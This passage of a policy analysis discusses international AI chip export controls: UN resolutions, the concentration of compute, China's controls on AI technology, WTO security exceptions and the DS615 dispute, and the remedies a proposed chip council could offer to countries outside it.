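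The UN General Assembly lists 28 sponsors of the 2024 draft, including Russia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Venezuela. China, Russia and Belarus belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the arrangements the draft criticises. None of the five countries that Washington named in November 2026 as likely smuggling routes sponsored the draft, although they have the most direct grievance about chips.

China's foreign ministry welcomed the resolution when the General Assembly adopted it for the fourth time, on 4 December 2026 Beijing time. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the high vote showed how unpopular it was to abuse export controls and build a "technology iron curtain", according to Xinhua's *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026). Guo also linked the resolution to AI and the widening gap between rich and poor countries. A month earlier, after the committee vote, a ministry spokeswoman had stressed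 the UN's role and the rights of developing countries, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026). The ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024) describes the aim as advancing non-proliferation and peaceful uses together.

Russia has taken up the theme for AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the General Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the civilian uses of AI in November 2026, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua also sponsored it. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said the sponsors wanted wider access for developing countries and no monopoly by a few companies and states. The vote was almost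 the same as the one on China's first resolution five years earlier, though the two texts cover different subjects. Dozens of countries abstained both times, which means that many governments that might be expected to resent supplier clubs did not side with China or Russia.

### Trade policy, concentration and company influence

Critics also suspect that security is an excuse. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), China accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far (Kanth, 2022, *Trade*). American officials have since made this accusation easier to believe by letting Nvidia sell the H20 and H200 in China in return for a share of the revenue. They may have decided that the risk was small and the money was a bonus, but a buyer in a third country could reasonably wonder whether its own licence depended on what it was willing to pay.

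The objection that computing power is concentrated in a few countries is harder to answer. The UN's scientific panel puts 90 per cent of the power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers in the United States and China, and Quartz cites the same figure from the Stanford AI Index. The other 10 per cent is spread over countries with about 6.5 billion people. Per person, the United States has roughly 140 times as much as these countries. This comparison overstates the gap in use, because people everywhere send questions to American data centres, but it is a fair measure of who could train a large model.

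Export controls would not narrow this gap. If the council limited a country of 50 million people to 20,000 H100s a year but left five American companies free to buy millions for use at home, it would struggle to present the limit as a safety measure. Governments that wanted a cap on training could best answer the charge of monopoly, because the cap would bind those companies too.

Companies influence the numbers in the rules. The White House used an industry forecast to justify raising the computer limit in 2002, and the January 2026 limits for China closely fitted two American chips. Executives now sit on international bodies as well. Tanner and colleagues describe a commission of about 44 members that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026, with heads of state from countries such as Rwanda, Nigeria and Kazakhstan alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Brad Smith.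 Its main aim is to connect the 2.2 billion people who are offline, and it sets no chip limits. But a poor country with no chip engineers of its own would probably turn to executives like these for advice on a threshold.

### China's own controls

While sponsoring these resolutions, China has built an export control system that goes far beyond the lists agreed in the regimes. It has restricted gallium, germanium and heavy rare earths, which chipmakers need (Teer 2025, *Semiconductors*). According to SIPRI, Beijing has sometimes imposed controls suddenly and withdrawn them quickly without giving clear technical reasons. China's official reason for restricting European companies was their arms sales to Taiwan, but the restrictions came one day after the EU sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia's arms industry.

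In October 2026 Beijing extended its controls to AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out a proposal to prohibit or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for:

- the weights, source code and architecture of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or with at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten for certain abilities
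- some technologies for designing AI and memory chips
- some methods of connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

Since 16 October exporters have had to register any such export with the commerce ministry, even though the list is not final.

The ministry calls the new controls "precise and limited", and the exemptions are generous. They cover any technology already public, including models whose developers have released the weights. Foreigners can also use a restricted model over the internet, but a company needs a licence to install it on servers abroad. A Malaysian hospital could send questions to a restricted model in China but might have to wait for Beijing's permission to run it on its own machines, where patients' records would stay in Malaysia.

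Beijing's complaint now applies to Beijing too, since other countries had no say in these rules either. That makes China a weaker spokesman for the buyers, but the objection is just as strong when it comes from a country such as Malaysia, which depends on both powers for AI and has no vote in either system.

### How supplier groups defend themselves

Supporters of export controls point out that governments have a duty to prevent dangerous trade, whether or not the buyers approve. SIPRI's Bromley and Maletta trace this duty to international law, including the Geneva Conventions and Resolution 1540. The duty strongly supports controls on centrifuge parts, but it covers AI chips only where they would help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or commit war crimes, because no treaty or Security Council resolution deals with computing power. The argument would therefore help a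 council worried about dangerous users much more than one trying to hold back a rival.

They can also say that the regimes' lists apply to every destination. Under Wassenaar's founding text, the arrangement will not be directed against any state or group of states, and a listed laser needs a licence whether it is going to Peru or to Iran. Governments do treat destinations differently when they issue licences, and the EU lets exporters send many listed goods to a few close partners under a general authorisation. But the lists are still more even-handed than the American chip rules, which name the countries they cover. The published tests suggested for buyer countries would give a council the same advantage.

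Some former critics of export control groups have joined them. India's nuclear test of 1974 prompted suppliers to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and for decades Indian governments complained that rich countries were denying them technology. India entered the missile regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. Mexico also had doubts at first and later became a member. India wanted easier access to American technology and the standing that membership brought, so its decision is better evidence that governments prefer to be members than that their earlier complaints were wrong.

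Bromley and Maletta fear that the regimes are now losing this hard-won acceptance. They argue that governments trust one another less when the United States trades controls for economic concessions or China uses them to punish Japan. This also weakens the regimes, because buyers stop believing that any export control serves a common purpose. More governments may copy the tactic, and licensing officers busy with trade disputes may miss a shipment that matters.

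The argument is plausible, though they don't measure the loss of trust and they note that the regimes have kept working. CoCom also complicates it, because the West aimed CoCom's lists at the Soviet bloc, yet dozens of countries now voluntarily use the lists that grew out of them. A list can evidently outlive a narrow purpose if governments later apply it to everyone. It is harder to see how a list could recover from being traded for soybean purchases or lower tariffs, because buyers would know that the security reasons had been negotiable.

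### What trade law allows

The WTO has 166 members, including China, Taiwan, the United States, South Korea, the Netherlands, Malaysia and the Gulf states. Unlike the three hosts suggested for the council, it can include both Taiwan and China, because Taiwan joined as a separate customs territory. However, one of its rules prohibits most of what the council would do.

Article XI:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members to restrict exports to one another by quotas, licences or any other means except duties, taxes or other charges. Other articles require them to treat all members alike, including when they share out a quota. Licences, buyer classes and national quotas for chips would break these rules unless an exception applied.

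The main exception is Article XXI, which lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. It covers nuclear materials, trade in arms and in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States argues that a government alone can judge whether the exception applies. But in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel held that although a government decides what its security requires, panels can check whether one of the listed situations exists and whether the measure has some plausible connection to it. In December 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the United States had defended as national security measures.

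A ban on selling AI chips to a Chinese military laboratory would easily pass the 2019 test, but a ban on selling them to an online shop would be harder to defend. Washington would have to show either that chips sold to civilian companies end up serving the army or that relations with China amount to an emergency, and the fee on H200 sales would not help it do so.

#### China's case, DS615

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, two months after the first of them. WTO's *United States* (2022) is China's formal request for consultations, the talks required before a ruling. The claims rest on Article XI:1, on the duty to treat members alike, and on the agreements covering services, investment and intellectual property. China's commerce ministry said it was defending its legitimate interests, while a spokesman for the US Trade Representative (USTR) replied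 that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022).

Other members can ask to join such talks, but the government facing the complaint decides whether to let them in. Washington sent a letter from the US Trade Representative accepting Taiwan, which had pointed to its 26 per cent share of global semiconductor revenue. It refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, as Taipei Times (2023) reported.

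USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* still lists the case as pending, with no panel, though China could have asked for one from February 2023.

A victory would probably have done China little good. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven seats were all vacant by 2022 because the United States had blocked new appointments for years. An appeal now leaves a ruling without legal force, as China found in another case this year. In January a panel ruled that American tax credits for clean energy unlawfully favoured American-made components, in a dispute that 24 other members had joined as third parties, according to the South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* records that the United States appealed, so members could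 not adopt the ruling. USTR (2026) had already called the existing WTO rules "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity in China.

Beijing may also be reluctant to pursue the case because a ruling that narrowed the security exception would make its current export controls on minerals harder to defend. It lost WTO cases over its export limits on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014, and then removed those limits.

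The council could therefore expect little legal trouble in practice, but it should not rely on having a court that doesn't function. The safest legal protection would be a Security Council resolution, because GATT also exempts measures that members take under the UN Charter to keep the peace. A second option is a waiver from the WTO's members. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, in which participating governments agree to trade rough diamonds only with one another to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. Both options would require China at least not to object, which a council aimed at China could not expect.

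### What the council could offer outsiders

#### Reasons

The easiest remedy is for the council to publish its reasons. For each limit, it would explain which harm the limit is meant to prevent, why the number is not higher or lower, and which companies asked for a change. Published reasons can be poor, as they were in 2002, but outsiders can at least check them.

European chip companies also seem to want rules they can predict. In April 2025 Teer ran a workshop with company and research representatives on possible future control systems, and nine of them completed the final survey. They rated how well each system would serve the EU from 0 to 10, giving 2.8 to expanding American controls, 5.6 to a new CoCom set up through the G7 and 6.4 to a purely European system. They preferred a predictable system even if it blocked more of their trade with China. The sample is tiny, but the respondents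 had commercial reasons to prefer the loosest rules.

#### Seats

Observers from buyer countries could read proposals and comment on them. The council should let regional groups choose the observers, because suppliers would probably admit only friendly countries, as Washington did in DS615. Observers should not get advance notice of tighter chip limits, since their companies could stock up.

A seat without a vote makes the procedure more open but does little to win the consent of those left out. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, gives its members a stronger say. When they cannot agree on tighter limits, they need a two-thirds vote that includes separate majorities of the developing and the developed countries. The council could require similar separate majorities of suppliers and buyers for the buyer classes and inspection rules, which affect buyers most, and leave the technical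 limits to the suppliers. Suppliers would lose some control over who gets chips, but they would have more reason to expect buyers to enforce the rules.

#### Appeals

A company refused a licence could use the 30-day appeal panel suggested for buyers, and governments should be able to do the same when the council puts their country in a low class. The WTO's experience suggests that if members must agree on each new judge, a single government can close the court by refusing. The council could avoid this by having each member name two people to a standing list and drawing its panels from that list by lot.

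#### Guaranteed computing

Poorer countries mostly want chips, which votes and appeals would not supply. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that quotas should reflect "safety, geopolitical, and developmental considerations", but do not explain how to weigh these against each other. At the Geneva dialogue in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries.

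The NPT is the obvious model, and its record is mixed. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €100 million a year on technical cooperation, helping countries with cancer treatment, crop breeding and water supplies. Many governments still feel cheated, chiefly because the nuclear powers have not disarmed, although the treaty requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). In 2008 nuclear suppliers also agreed to trade with India, which had never signed the treaty, so members could fairly ask what they had gained by giving up nuclear weapons.

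Members of the Montreal Protocol made a more definite promise to developing countries. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but China and India held back until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs. Both joined soon afterwards. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every UN member has ratified the treaty.

A chip council could promise a fixed number of chips in the same way. Suppose it guaranteed each of the 50 poorest countries 1,000 H100-equivalents. The total of 50,000 would be about 0.2 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026. At the H100's 2022 price, the chips would cost $1.7 billion, well over ten times the nuclear agency's yearly budget for technical cooperation. A charge of about 0.2 per cent on the value of Nvidia's sales would pay for the chips, but not for the buildings, engineers and electricity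 needed to run them.

Many of these countries would get more from computing time than from chips. The council could pool the 50,000 chips in five or six certified regional data centres and give each country a fixed share of the hours. Because most countries would then depend on a foreign host, the council would have to promise to cut a country's hours only for proven misuse or diversion, and to let the appeal panel restore them.

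A council that caps training could easily make this offer of computing time, because it would already be monitoring the data centres. A council that aims to hold back a rival would find it harder, because the United States would want to cut off the computing time if a recipient grew close to Beijing. A government that expected this would trust the promise less and might accept Chinese computing instead.
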